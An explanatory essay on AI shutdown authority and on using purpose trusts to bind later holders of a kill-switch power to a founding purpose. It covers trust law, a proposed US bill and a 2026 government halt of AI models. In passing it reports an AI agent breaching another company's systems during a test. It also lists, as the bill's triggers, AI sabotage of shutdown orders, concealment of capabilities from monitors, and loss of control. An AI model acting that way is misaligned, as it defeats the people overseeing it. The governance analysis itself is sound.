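# Binding Future Holders of AI Shutdown Authority to an Original Purpose

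## The power to stop an AI system and the problem of its later holders

Shutdown authority is the recognised right to order a company or other operator to stop an AI system, suspend it or hold back its release. The holder of this right at a given time may be a chief executive, a board of directors, a safety committee, a government minister or a group of trustees. Holders retire, lose elections, change jobs and die, but the right usually outlasts them and eventually passes to people its creators never met.

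A change in who holds the power to stop an AI system matters when the creators of that power had a particular reason for it, such as keeping a dangerous model away from the public. The written statement of that reason is the founding purpose. A later holder may not share this purpose, may gain by ignoring it, or may sincerely interpret it in a way the creators would not have expected. Lawyers face the same problem with gifts of money and land, where a donor's instructions have to govern people born after the donor's death, and much of what they have learned about it is in trust law.

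### Three things people call a kill switch

Public debate uses "kill switch" and "shutdown authority" loosely, for at least three different things.

The simplest form of power to stop an AI system is the technical means of doing so. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, has a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more drastic measure, AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation.

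In the strict sense, shutdown authority is only the legal right to order a halt, not the technical ability to carry it out. A person can have either without the other. An engineer, for example, may be able to switch off a model without having any right to do so. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill now before the US Congress, puts the two in different subsections. One would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The next would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

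A statute or deed can determine who holds the right to stop an AI system, but not who influences the holder. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that took two Anthropic models offline. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, traces the order to Amazon, whose security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary, and the order followed within about a day. Amazon had no authority to halt the models, but it was a major investor in Anthropic, a supplier of its computing power and a competitor.

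### Where the right sits today

Inside AI companies, the right to stop a system mostly belongs to managers, subject to some outside check. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) examines who holds it at two leading developers. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a safety committee in the controlling non-profit can halt a release. At Anthropic, a trust set up to protect the company's mission can appoint four of the seven directors. It is less clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board.

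Companies that only use AI may have nobody with the power to stop it. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, the head of AI and data governance at Adobe writes that in most companies the person with authority to stop a harmful model "either doesn't exist or is a paper tiger". Ethics officers and governance councils can flag a problem, but the decision usually belongs to someone whose main job is shipping products. This is one practitioner's judgement, not a survey. Adobe had its AI steering committee report to the trust and security organisation, so that the person who can refuse does not work for the person who gains from going ahead.

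Legislators have so far done more about the technical means of stopping an AI system than about the right to stop one. The European Union's AI Act, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a halt in a safe state. According to the AI Act Documents edition of *Article 14*, this duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. It covers only the people who oversee a particular system in use, and does not create an outside body with the right to halt a developer's models.

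California came close to a shutdown requirement in 2024. Its bill SB 1047 would have required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a large model, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that he returned to the idea two years later, after a run of incidents with rogue AI systems. In his new executive order, Newsom asks experts to consider a shutoff but does not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). California, New York and Illinois do have laws on the most powerful models, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering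 transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The AI Kill Switch Act would go further. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. At the end of November it was still in committee, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The Secretary could order a halt after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

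- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

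Under the bill, the Secretary "may" order a halt, so a future Secretary who never ordered one would not breach any duty. The bill requires a report to Congress after each order, but not after a decision to leave a system running. Its definition of an incident also has a gap, because it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. As Broadband Breakfast points out, that breach began inside an OpenAI test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

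Meanwhile the US government has halted two models without any such statute. In May 2026 a lawyer wrote in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* that no government had the legal power to halt a frontier system in mid-deployment. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest and most powerful models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order probably rested on export control law, which lets the department impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). On 26 June the government let a limited set of vetted users back on to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic did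 not go to court, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), although one of its customers did.

Congress wrote export control law to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The law states no purpose for halting AI models and no standard for when to do it, and Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". An official who uses the same law again in ten years will therefore have no original purpose about AI to follow. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find that the wider debate also has no clear answer on who should order a shutdown, what it should cover or when it would be justified.

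### Capture, drift and disuse

A holder can fail even a clear founding purpose in several ways. One is capture, in which the holder comes to serve an outside interest, such as investors, managers or a government. A trustee who hopes for a seat on the developer's board, or a regulator who depends on the industry for information, may favor the developer without any bribe or bargain. Rasser describes the June halt as a different kind of capture, because a rival's private report prompted it and officials settled the matter behind closed doors. Those facts show that the process was weak, but they do not prove that the officials served Amazon's interest, since a real security worry could have led to the same events.

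Drift is slower, and no one is to blame for it. The holders' understanding of the purpose changes in small steps that each seem reasonable at the time. Suppose a committee has the task of preventing catastrophic harm, which its first members take to mean harm such as engineered diseases and attacks on power grids. No such case arises for years, so the committee spends its meetings on the complaints it does receive, which are about biased or offensive answers. New members learn the job from the minutes of those meetings. The committee may end up diligent and independent but unprepared for the catastrophes it was set up to prevent.

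Disuse also makes a power hard to exercise. The standard example is the British monarch's power to refuse assent to a bill, which no monarch has used since Queen Anne in 1708. No statute abolished it, yet a refusal today would cause a constitutional crisis. A shutdown power could fall into disuse in the same way. Customers and investors would plan on the assumption that no halt will come, and the staff who knew how to assess a case would move on. The first holder to act after twenty quiet years would have to defend the existence of the power as well as the particular order. This argument rests on analogy, because shutdown powers over AI are too new for anyone to have observed this.

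### Failing to halt and halting wrongly

A holder can make two opposite mistakes, leaving a dangerous system running or stopping one that ought to run, and it can be hard to tell which has occurred. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the flaw in Fable 5 enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says instead that the company had reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Inaction would have been the mistake if Sacks was right, whereas the halt was the mistake if Anthropic was right. The government never published its letter, and Rasser notes that it remains unclear whether any third party checked the technical claims.

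The harm from a halt is easy to see. The June order took a model away for 18 days from what Anthropic estimated were hundreds of millions of people, and Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. People harmed by a wrongful halt know at once that they were harmed and whom to blame, whereas the harm from a failure to halt may come much later and fall on people who never learn that anyone could have prevented it. A holder can therefore expect most of the pressure to be against halting.

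Rules that guard against mistaken shutdowns tend to make failures to shut down more likely, and vice versa. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. Rasser instead proposes that an emergency order lapse unless the government produces an independently validated finding in time. If officials are slow or unsure, the system therefore stays off under the bill but comes back on under Rasser's proposal. Both allow lesser measures, such as restricting one capability or narrowing access, which make a mistaken order less harmful. These measures might also keep the power from falling into disuse, because its holder can take small steps more often.

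### What a trust is

In a trust, one person, the settlor, hands property or a power to others, the trustees, who must use it as the settlor's terms require. The document containing those terms is the trust deed. In an ordinary family trust, the terms favour particular people, the beneficiaries. For example, a woman leaves shares to two friends, who must invest them and pay the income to her grandchildren. The friends legally own the shares but may not treat them as their own.

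Trustees owe fiduciary duties, which are the strict duties that the law places on someone who manages another's affairs. The central duty is loyalty, which requires a trustee to act for the beneficiaries or the stated purpose, avoid conflicts of interest, and not profit from the position without permission. Trustees must also take reasonable care. A beneficiary who suspects a breach can sue, and the court can remove the trustees or make them repay the loss. Trusts appeal to anyone who wants to bind later holders of a power mainly because these duties go with the office, so a trustee who joins forty years later owes the same duties as the first trustees.

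A charitable trust serves a purpose that the law recognises as charitable, such as relieving poverty or advancing education, and it must benefit the public. It can last indefinitely. It has no beneficiaries in the grandchildren's position, so a public official mainly enforces it, usually the state's attorney general in the United States.

Most experience with long-lived trusts comes from endowments, which are funds that pay for a continuing purpose. Their trustees make grants every year, and anyone can compare the grants with the deed. Faithful trustees are harder to recognise when they hold a power to halt, because they may do nothing for decades. From outside, loyal trustees who see no danger look the same as captured trustees who ignore a real one.

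Unlike an endowment, the power to stop an AI system is never used up, so it has no natural end, and auditors cannot detect its misuse by looking for missing money. Trustees could still give its value away, because a quiet understanding that they will never use it would be worth a great deal to the developer's investors. They will also hear mostly from people who want them not to use their power, whereas trustees of an endowment deal mostly with people who want them to use theirs.

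### The example trust

An invented case helps to make these problems concrete. A settlor who is worried about what one AI developer may build creates a trust with five trustees. The trustees have a single power, which is to order that developer to suspend its AI models, and the developer has agreed by contract to obey. They cannot appoint its directors, direct its research or touch its money. At the start the deed has one operative clause:

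*1. The trustees may order the developer to suspend any or all of its AI models, and the developer shall comply without delay.*

Clause 1 may be enough for the first five trustees, because the settlor chose them, has talked to them at length and can telephone them. Thirty years later, the settlor and all five trustees are gone, and five successors the settlor never met have only clause 1 to guide them. It gives no reason for the power and does not specify when they must use it. It also leaves open who replaces them, who could take them to court, what happens if the original danger disappears and whether the arrangement ever ends. The rest of the deed has to supply these terms.

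A right to halt an AI system is worth nothing if the system cannot be stopped, and no clause can supply the technical means to stop it. An order to the developer will not stop copies of a model running on computers that the developer does not control. In the United States, Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes a supporter of the bill as saying that no law guarantees that companies can shut down even their own systems. Whether a system can be stopped is a question for engineers, and the example trust assumes that this developer can switch off its models when the trustees tell it to.

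## Purpose trusts: holding a power for a purpose instead of a person

The example trust serves a purpose, and no particular person benefits from it as a grandchild would from a family trust. It would probably be void under traditional English law, because judges have long refused to recognise a trust for a purpose unless the purpose is charitable. Jersey, the Cayman Islands, Guernsey and Delaware have passed statutes that allow non-charitable purpose trusts on certain conditions. A settlor who wants to use one to bind later holders of shutdown authority has to set it up under such a statute.

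### The beneficiary principle

Lawyers call the traditional rule the beneficiary principle. A trust must have beneficiaries who can enforce it, or it must be charitable.

The rule exists because courts act against trustees who neglect their duties only when someone with standing (the right to bring a matter before the court) complains. Beneficiaries have standing, but a settlor normally does not, having given the property away. If a trust has a purpose and no beneficiaries, nobody can complain, and the trustees can ignore the purpose without consequence. The courts concluded that an obligation nobody can enforce is not a duty, so they treat such a trust as void from the beginning. The trustees then usually hold the property for the settlor or the settlor's heirs. Heirs who acquired a right to halt a company's AI models in this way could sell the company a release from it.

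The principle goes back to *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804). A woman had left the rest of her estate to the bishop to spend on such "objects of benevolence and liberality" as he approved. Benevolence is wider than charity, so the exception for charities did not apply. The gift failed because the court held that a trust needs somebody "in whose favour the court can decree performance". In *Re Endacott* (1960), the Court of Appeal applied the same rule to a man's gift to his parish council for "some useful memorial to myself". *Non Charitable Purpose Trusts in the Channel Islands* (Heape, 2008) quotes Lord Evershed's remark in that case that perhaps no principle had greater authority behind it. Courts had upheld a few trusts to look after animals or maintain graves, but treat them as anomalies.

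*Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952) is closer to the example trust, because its founder also wanted trustees to keep a company faithful to an ideal. Waldorf Astor put shares in The Observer Limited, which published the newspaper, into a settlement. The trustees were to spend the income on various purposes, including "the preservation of the independence and integrity of newspapers" and good understanding between nations. According to The Spectator's *Newspaper Trusts* (1952), the case was a "purely friendly action", which the parties brought to settle any doubt about the trust's validity while its main founder was still alive.

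Mr Justice Roxburgh held that the trusts of the income were void for two reasons. First, nobody could enforce them. The purposes were not charitable, so the Attorney General could not sue, and there were no beneficiaries who could. He said that a court of equity does not recognise a trust "which it cannot both enforce and control". He also worried that large funds might build up for purposes that no court or government department could supervise or reform. Second, the purposes were too uncertain. A court cannot easily tell whether a given payment preserves the "integrity" of newspapers, so it could not have supervised the trustees even if someone had asked it to.

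The Observer's trustees seem to have lost less than this suggests. The Spectator reported that their powers and the continuity of the trust were now "beyond challenge", that only the provision for allocating the profits had failed, and that this could easily be put right. The magazine had similar safeguards of its own and favoured them, so its comment is weaker evidence than the judgment. If it is correct, the trustees kept control of the newspaper but had no binding duty to spend its profits on the founder's ideals. A shutdown trust in that position would have failed, because nobody could make its trustees use their power for its founding purpose.

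Clause 1 of the example trust would probably fare no better in an English court. *Re Denley* (1969) upheld a trust for a sports ground because the company employees it was meant for formed a definite group who could go to court to enforce it. But protection from a dangerous AI model benefits the whole public, which is far too large and indefinite a group for that reasoning to apply.

Charitable trusts are exempt from the beneficiary principle because a public official, such as the Attorney General in England or HM Procureur in Guernsey, can enforce them. The exception covers only purposes that are exclusively charitable, so one non-charitable aim can make the whole gift fail.

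### Statutes that allow purpose trusts

Judges objected to purpose trusts mainly because nobody could enforce them. A legislature can meet that objection by giving standing to an enforcer, whose job is to make the trustees comply. The four statutes differ on what happens when a trust has no enforcer.

Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, has allowed some non-charitable purpose trusts since 1996. Its *Trusts (Jersey) Law* (1984) still generally invalidates such trusts, but Article 12 makes an exception. *Purpose trusts in Jersey*, a guide by the law firm Collas Crill, explains that the trust is valid if its terms provide for appointing an enforcer, and for appointing a new one whenever there is none. A deed that names a first enforcer but has no means of replacing that person therefore does not qualify. There are few limits on the purpose. Ogier, another law firm, lists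 two: it must not be illegal or contrary to public policy, and it must not benefit only the trustee. Since 2012 the purpose can simply be to hold an asset. The statutory definition also covers the exercise of functions, which suits trustees whose job is to decide whether to give an order. A Jersey trust can last indefinitely.

Guernsey's 2007 law closely follows Jersey's. Betley's *New Guernsey Trust Law* notes that a purpose trust must be in writing and provide for an enforcer, and Mourant's guide *Guernsey* adds that the enforcer cannot also be the trustee. An earlier Guernsey law ended most non-charitable trusts after 100 years, but *Trusts Law Amendments* (2026), from Guernsey's Committee for Economic Development, confirms that trusts created under the 2007 law have no time limit. Guernsey's parliament approved further changes on 20 May 2026. None of those listed in Walkers' *Guernsey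 Trusts Law reforms* (2026) affects the requirement for an enforcer, but one reduces the minimum number of trustees from two to one unless the deed provides otherwise. A settlor who wants five people to share the decision to halt a model should therefore state a minimum in the deed, or deaths and resignations could leave the decision to one person.

The Cayman Islands enacted their Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law, or STAR, in 1997. It is now in Part VIII of the Trusts Act, according to Carey Olsen's *A guide to Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2025). Under the *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* (2020), a written document creates a STAR trust by declaring that the regime applies. Its objects can be people, purposes or both, and the purposes can be of any kind as long as they are lawful and not contrary to public policy. If no enforcer is fit and willing to act, the trustee must apply to the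 court within 30 days. A trustee who knowingly fails to do so commits an offence and faces a fine of ten thousand dollars, but the trust remains valid.

The STAR regime also deals with the second problem in *Re Astor*. Vague wording does not by itself make a STAR trust void. The deed can give the trustee or someone else the power to resolve an uncertainty, and otherwise the court can rewrite the trust or settle a plan for running it. The court may declare the trust void only if nobody can work out the settlor's general intention. This protects a carelessly worded trust from failing, but it can also let the purpose drift. If the deed lets the trustees resolve uncertainties in their own purpose, each generation of trustees can narrow or widen it while staying within the deed.

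Part VIII sets no limit on how long a STAR trust may last. The general Cayman rule limited family trusts to 150 years. Since 22 August 2024, the deed of a new trust has been able to exclude that rule, unless the trust holds land in the islands, according to Harneys' *Into Perpetuity* (2026).

Delaware's provision is section 3556 of title 12 of its code, which Anthropic has also used for its own trust. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* revised it in 2025. A trust is valid under the section if its declared purpose is "not impossible of attainment", even if that purpose is not charitable. The deed may appoint an enforcer. If there is none, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for trust and company disputes, can appoint one. The section sets no time limit of its own.

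The words "not impossible of attainment" affect how a founding purpose should be worded. If a trust's purpose is "to ensure that AI never causes a catastrophe", an opponent could argue that nobody can achieve it. A trust to decide when one developer's models are too dangerous to run, and to halt them in that case, avoids this argument because five people can plainly do that.

| | What makes the trust valid | How long it may last | Whether an enforcer is compulsory |
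|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey | A lawful purpose, and terms that provide for an enforcer and for replacements | No limit | Yes. Without those terms the trust is void |
| Guernsey | The same, in writing | No limit for trusts created under the 2007 law | Yes. Without those terms the trust is void |
| Cayman Islands (STAR) | A lawful purpose, and a written declaration that the regime applies | No limit in Part VIII, and new deeds can exclude the general rule | The deed need not provide for one, but the trustee must go to court within 30 days if there is none |
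| Delaware | A declared purpose that is not impossible | No limit in section 3556 | No, but the Court of Chancery can appoint one |

Heape argues that Jersey and Guernsey are too strict. Their courts can appoint an enforcer whenever one is missing, so there is little reason to void a trust because its deed doesn't provide for appointing one. He considers the requirement a leftover from the beneficiary principle and prefers the Cayman approach. His argument is stronger for a shutdown trust than for the commercial trusts these islands usually handle, because the developer would have a financial reason to search the deed for defects, perhaps decades after the settlor's death. A missing clause on replacement enforcers could give it grounds to have the trust voided.

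Delaware's more relaxed rule, in section 3556, does not require trustees to tell anyone that the enforcer's post is empty, so a trust could run for years without an enforcer. By default, a person who asks the court to appoint one must have an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest", so someone who fears a dangerous AI model only as a member of the public might not qualify. A further reform in July 2026 allows some vacancies to be filled without going to court, but according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026), it gives this power to the beneficiaries, and a pure purpose trust has none. The settlor of such a trust in Delaware should therefore copy the Jersey requirement into the deed.

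It is also uncertain whether courts elsewhere would respect an offshore purpose trust. Heape described the question as unresolved in 2008. It would arise if, for example, the enforcer of a Jersey trust had to ask a Californian court to act against trustees living there. A Delaware trust is less likely to face this problem when the developer and trustees are American, since several other US states have also abandoned the beneficiary principle.

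### What the trustees would hold

A bare right to give orders is not obviously property, so a settlor has to consider what exactly goes into the trust.

The most direct answer is in Cayman law, where the statutory definition of a trust "includes a trust of a power". A power counts as held in trust if its holder has any duty to exercise it or consider exercising it. The word "may" in clause 1 of the example trust imposes no such duty, so the deed would need to add one.

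Unless the court allows otherwise, the trustees of a STAR trust must include a trust corporation, in practice a professional trust company, so the five individuals in the example trust could not be the only trustees. They could instead hold the power to halt while a trust company acted as trustee, because the requirement does not apply to people who hold a power under the deed without being trustees. A settlor who separated the roles this way in Guernsey would have to be careful, because the Committee for Economic Development explains that, under the 2007 law, powers given to outsiders carry no fiduciary duty by default. The 2026 reforms reverse this presumption, and the committee proposed that the change apply only to later trusts.

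Elsewhere it is safer to attach the power to something that a trust can clearly hold. The main candidates are a special share in the developer, a contractual promise by the developer, and the credentials needed to run its models. Each has to survive the developer's insolvency, the sale of the company and the transfer of a model to another firm. There is little experience of these events with AI models, so the assessment below relies on ordinary company, contract and insolvency law, mainly American.

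A special share is an ordinary thing for a purpose trust to hold. Mourant notes that purpose trusts often hold the shares of companies set up for a single financial transaction. The developer would issue one special share, and its charter would give the holder of that share the right to order a halt. The special share remains if a buyer acquires the other shares. A merger is more dangerous because its terms can convert or cancel existing shares, so the charter must also require the special shareholder's consent to a merger or to any change in the share's rights. Insolvency weakens the share considerably, because shareholders rank behind creditors and whoever takes charge of the company's assets may sell the models to raise money. The same problem arises when a solvent developer transfers a model, because the trustees have no share in the firm that now runs it.

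A special share can also create a conflict between the trustees' duties and the trust's purpose. Jersey law requires trustees to preserve and enhance the value of the trust property as far as is reasonable, unless the deed provides otherwise. If the share had any financial value, the trustees could cite this duty as a reason never to stop the developer's most profitable model. The deed should exclude the duty, and the share should carry no right to dividends.

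To create a contractual right, the developer promises the trustees that it will obey an order to halt. Lawyers call this a thing in action, a right that its owner can enforce only by suing, and the Cayman statute expressly includes such rights in its definition of property. The promise survives an ordinary sale of the developer's shares because the same company is still bound. It does not automatically bind another firm that acquires a model, so the developer also has to promise not to hand over a model until the recipient has made the same promise to the trustees. If the trustees learn of a planned transfer in time, they can ask a court to stop it.

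A contract is weakest when the developer becomes insolvent. A company in US bankruptcy can usually reject a burdensome continuing contract, leaving the other side with a claim for damages. The trustees of a shutdown trust would have lost no money, so their claim might be worth almost nothing. They would be in a stronger position if the developer gave them a security interest in the models, as it would give a lender. But a bankruptcy court might still approve a sale of the models and move the trustees' claim to the proceeds, which would do little to help them stop a model.

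Custody of credentials gives the trustees part of the technical means of stopping a model. The developer could encrypt the model and give the trustees the key needed to start each new session. Courts often decline to treat information as property, but the trustees can own the device that stores the key, and a contract can set out when they may withhold the key. They would keep the device if the developer became insolvent or was sold, although a court could order them to give it up. Transferring the model to another firm is a problem only if that firm receives a copy that runs without the key. The developer's engineers could also make such a copy, so the trustees would need someone to inspect the system regularly.

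If the developer needs fresh credentials from the trustees every month, the model will shut down instead of continuing to run when the trust falls into disuse. That helps against trustees who neglect their task, but a lost key or a delayed appointment would also cut off every user. The trustees would also become a target for anyone who wanted to steal the key.

None of the three works well on its own when a model leaves an insolvent developer. A contract is the best basis for the example trust because it can bind a model's new owner if that owner agrees, and it does not require the trustees to run any technology. A more cautious settlor could add a special share to make the contract harder to cancel, or credentials to make it harder to ignore, but the trustees would then have more than the single power this trust gives them.

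### Charitable or non-charitable

A charitable trust has advantages for this use. It is valid without a special statute, courts in many countries recognise it, and a public official can enforce it even if the settlor forgot to appoint anyone to do so. Protecting people from a dangerous technology also clearly benefits the public.

It is less clear that a court would regard a private right to shut down one company's products as exclusively charitable, particularly if the founding purpose also told the trustees to weigh the developer's commercial interests. The larger difficulty is that enforcement depends on one public office, the attorney general's. According to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 1173 — Florida Trust Code* (2025), once the state's Attorney General has asserted authority to enforce a charitable trust administered there, no one else can represent the general public's interest in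 it. An attorney general may have little time for a trust that makes no grants and has never used its power. The developer may also be a major employer in the state or a supplier to its government, in which case capture of the attorney general would be as serious as capture of the trustees.

A non-charitable purpose trust lets the settlor choose both the purpose and the person who enforces it. It depends more on good drafting than a charitable trust does, because public officials have less responsibility for it. It is still usually the better choice for shutdown authority, because the purpose may not fit the legal definition of charity and the settlor can appoint an enforcer who understands AI and has no ties to the developer.

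The example trust therefore takes the non-charitable form. Assuming that its developer is American, Delaware is a sensible choice of law. It lets five individuals act as trustees of a STAR-like trust without the professional company that Cayman law requires, and Morris Nichols notes that a majority of three or more trustees can exercise a power unless the deed provides otherwise. In Jersey the default rule is that all the trustees must agree, so a single captured trustee could prevent every halt. The settlor adds a second clause to the deed:

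*2. This deed creates a trust for a non-charitable purpose under section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code. The trustees hold on that trust two promises made to them by the developer: (a) to obey any order under clause 1, and (b) not to give a copy of any of its AI models to anyone who has not first made the same two promises to the trustees.*

Promise (b) covers a buyer of the model and a cloud company that stores a copy. Each recipient makes both promises, so the obligation continues if the recipient passes the model on. Promise (b) also prevents the developer from publishing a model for anyone to download, because the developer could not obtain promises from every future user. Some developers would refuse to sign for that reason.

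Clause 2 does not yet give the example trust a secure legal basis, because Section 3556 applies to a trust for a declared purpose and the deed does not declare one.

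## Writing down when the power must be used

The deed of the example trust needs both a declared purpose and a test for when that purpose calls for a halt. The settlor could write the test as a rule, such as "halt any model that fails this evaluation", or as a standard, such as "halt any model that endangers the public". To apply the rule, a trustee only has to find out whether the model failed, whereas applying the standard also means deciding what counts as danger and how much of it the public should accept.

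### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Drafters settle a rule's content in advance but leave much of a standard's content to whoever later applies it. A good rule takes effort to write, which is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often, as with speeding. For rare and varied events, a standard usually takes less work, because nobody has to write provisions for cases that never arise. A standard therefore seems better suited to a power that trustees may use once in thirty years.

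That comparison is mainly about cost, but a settlor also worries about loyalty. Captured trustees could leave a dangerous model running for years while insisting that it did not "endanger the public". A court would struggle to prove them wrong because the phrase is vague, the same problem that troubled the judge in *Re Astor*. The trustees would find it harder to justify inaction if the trust's terms required them to shut down a model that failed a specified evaluation.

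Rules go out of date, though. In 2019 many people worried that language models would write convincing fake news. If a settlor had told trustees that year to halt any model that could write it, the trustees would now have to halt every popular chatbot. They would have no instructions about a model that finds security flaws in banks' software.

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not cover every situation that may arise. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that the owner of an asset decides what happens to it in the cases the contract leaves out. Because the developer owns the models, a deed containing only a list of tests would leave the developer to decide about every danger not on the list. A settlor who uses a rule therefore also needs a standard to cover the dangers the rule omits.

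A written condition may also limit a power without requiring anyone to use it, as in the AI Kill Switch Act. The officials who halted Anthropic's models in June 2026 had no written condition. They gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). "There's nothing open and public about how we are determining this," Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Fortune (2026).

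### How the trigger moves when the company grows

Under a standard, sensible trustees would weigh the danger of a model against the cost of stopping it. Let p be the chance that the model causes a disaster, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of halting. A halt is justified when p × L is greater than C. Dividing by L gives the lowest chance of disaster that justifies a halt:

p* = C / L

Suppose that the disaster would cost $10 trillion and that halting the developer's models would cost $50 billion. The threshold for halting them is then a 0.5% chance of disaster. Twenty years later, hospitals, banks and offices use the same models, and halting them would cost $500 billion, so the threshold is 5%. The trustees would have stopped a model with a 2% chance of disaster in the first year but would leave it running in the twentieth. The threshold rose tenfold because the company grew, even though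 the deed is unchanged, the trustees have acted in good faith, and nobody has captured them.

Part of this movement in the threshold is reasonable, because a halt does harm users. Wysopal pointed out that companies used the models halted in June to find flaws in their own code, so the halt hurt defenders as well as attackers. But under the formula, a developer also benefits from making its customers dependent. More powerful models might well do more damage, and if L also grew tenfold, the threshold would stay at 0.5%. The trustees are less likely to notice a rise in L, because customers and investors will keep them informed about C, while L remains a guess about an event that has never happened.

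The result also depends on which disasters the trustees consider and over what period. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a disaster would cause $200 billion in losses and halting would cost $50 billion, the threshold would be 25%. A 0.5% chance of disaster each year is about a 4.9% chance over ten years, so trustees could report either figure for the same model.

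If competitors have similar models, a halt removes only part of the risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2% with the model running and 1.8% without it. The halt then avoids an expected loss of only $20 billion, which is less than the original $50 billion cost. In a close race every developer can make this argument, and trustees who accept it may never halt anything.

### What the settlor can fix in advance

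The settlor could write the threshold itself into the deed, for example 0.5%. Growth in the company's value would then not change it. But the threshold would also stay the same when there was good reason to change it. If hospitals came to depend on a model, a sudden halt might kill people, and the trustees would still have to order it at 0.5% unless a court rewrote the deed.

Fixing the method instead gives later trustees more discretion. The deed could specify which harms to count, over what period, and whether to ignore the developer's lost profits and its rivals' behaviour. It should also specify how to combine the five trustees' opinions. If four trustees put the chance of disaster at 0.1% and the fifth puts it at 5%, the average is 1.08%, which is above the threshold, so the fifth trustee has in effect decided the matter. The median is 0.1%. Requiring three votes for a halt amounts to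 using the median, which makes it harder for one extreme or captured trustee to control the result.

Neither approach helps if the estimate of p is dishonest. Trustees who want to avoid a halt can report 0.4%, and nobody has a track record of predicting such disasters that would prove them wrong. The settlor could therefore require an estimate from outside evaluators. The conditions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for choosing external reviewers of its risk reports are a useful model. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, and the people involved may have no close personal relationships with anyone there. Their income and reputation should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic continuing to hire them.

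The company also acknowledges that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice". A deed that names one evaluator may outlive it, and if the evaluator's figure is binding, the developer could try to capture the evaluator instead of the trustees. It is safer to require the trustees to obtain an outside estimate and explain in writing any departure from it.

### How developers' own conditions have fared

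AI developers have already tried writing down when they would stop. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

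Anthropic soon had to revise the details. In October 2024 it replaced its predetermined tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the danger threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often to specify in advance. It also extended the time allowed between rounds of evaluations from three months to six, and listed small failures to follow the old policy, including a round that finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026).

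Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in March and May, but the May version kept the main public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In March Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, since capabilities did not fall neatly into levels. In May it exempted its security from having to stop theft by more kinds of insider, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that they hardly affected the risk.

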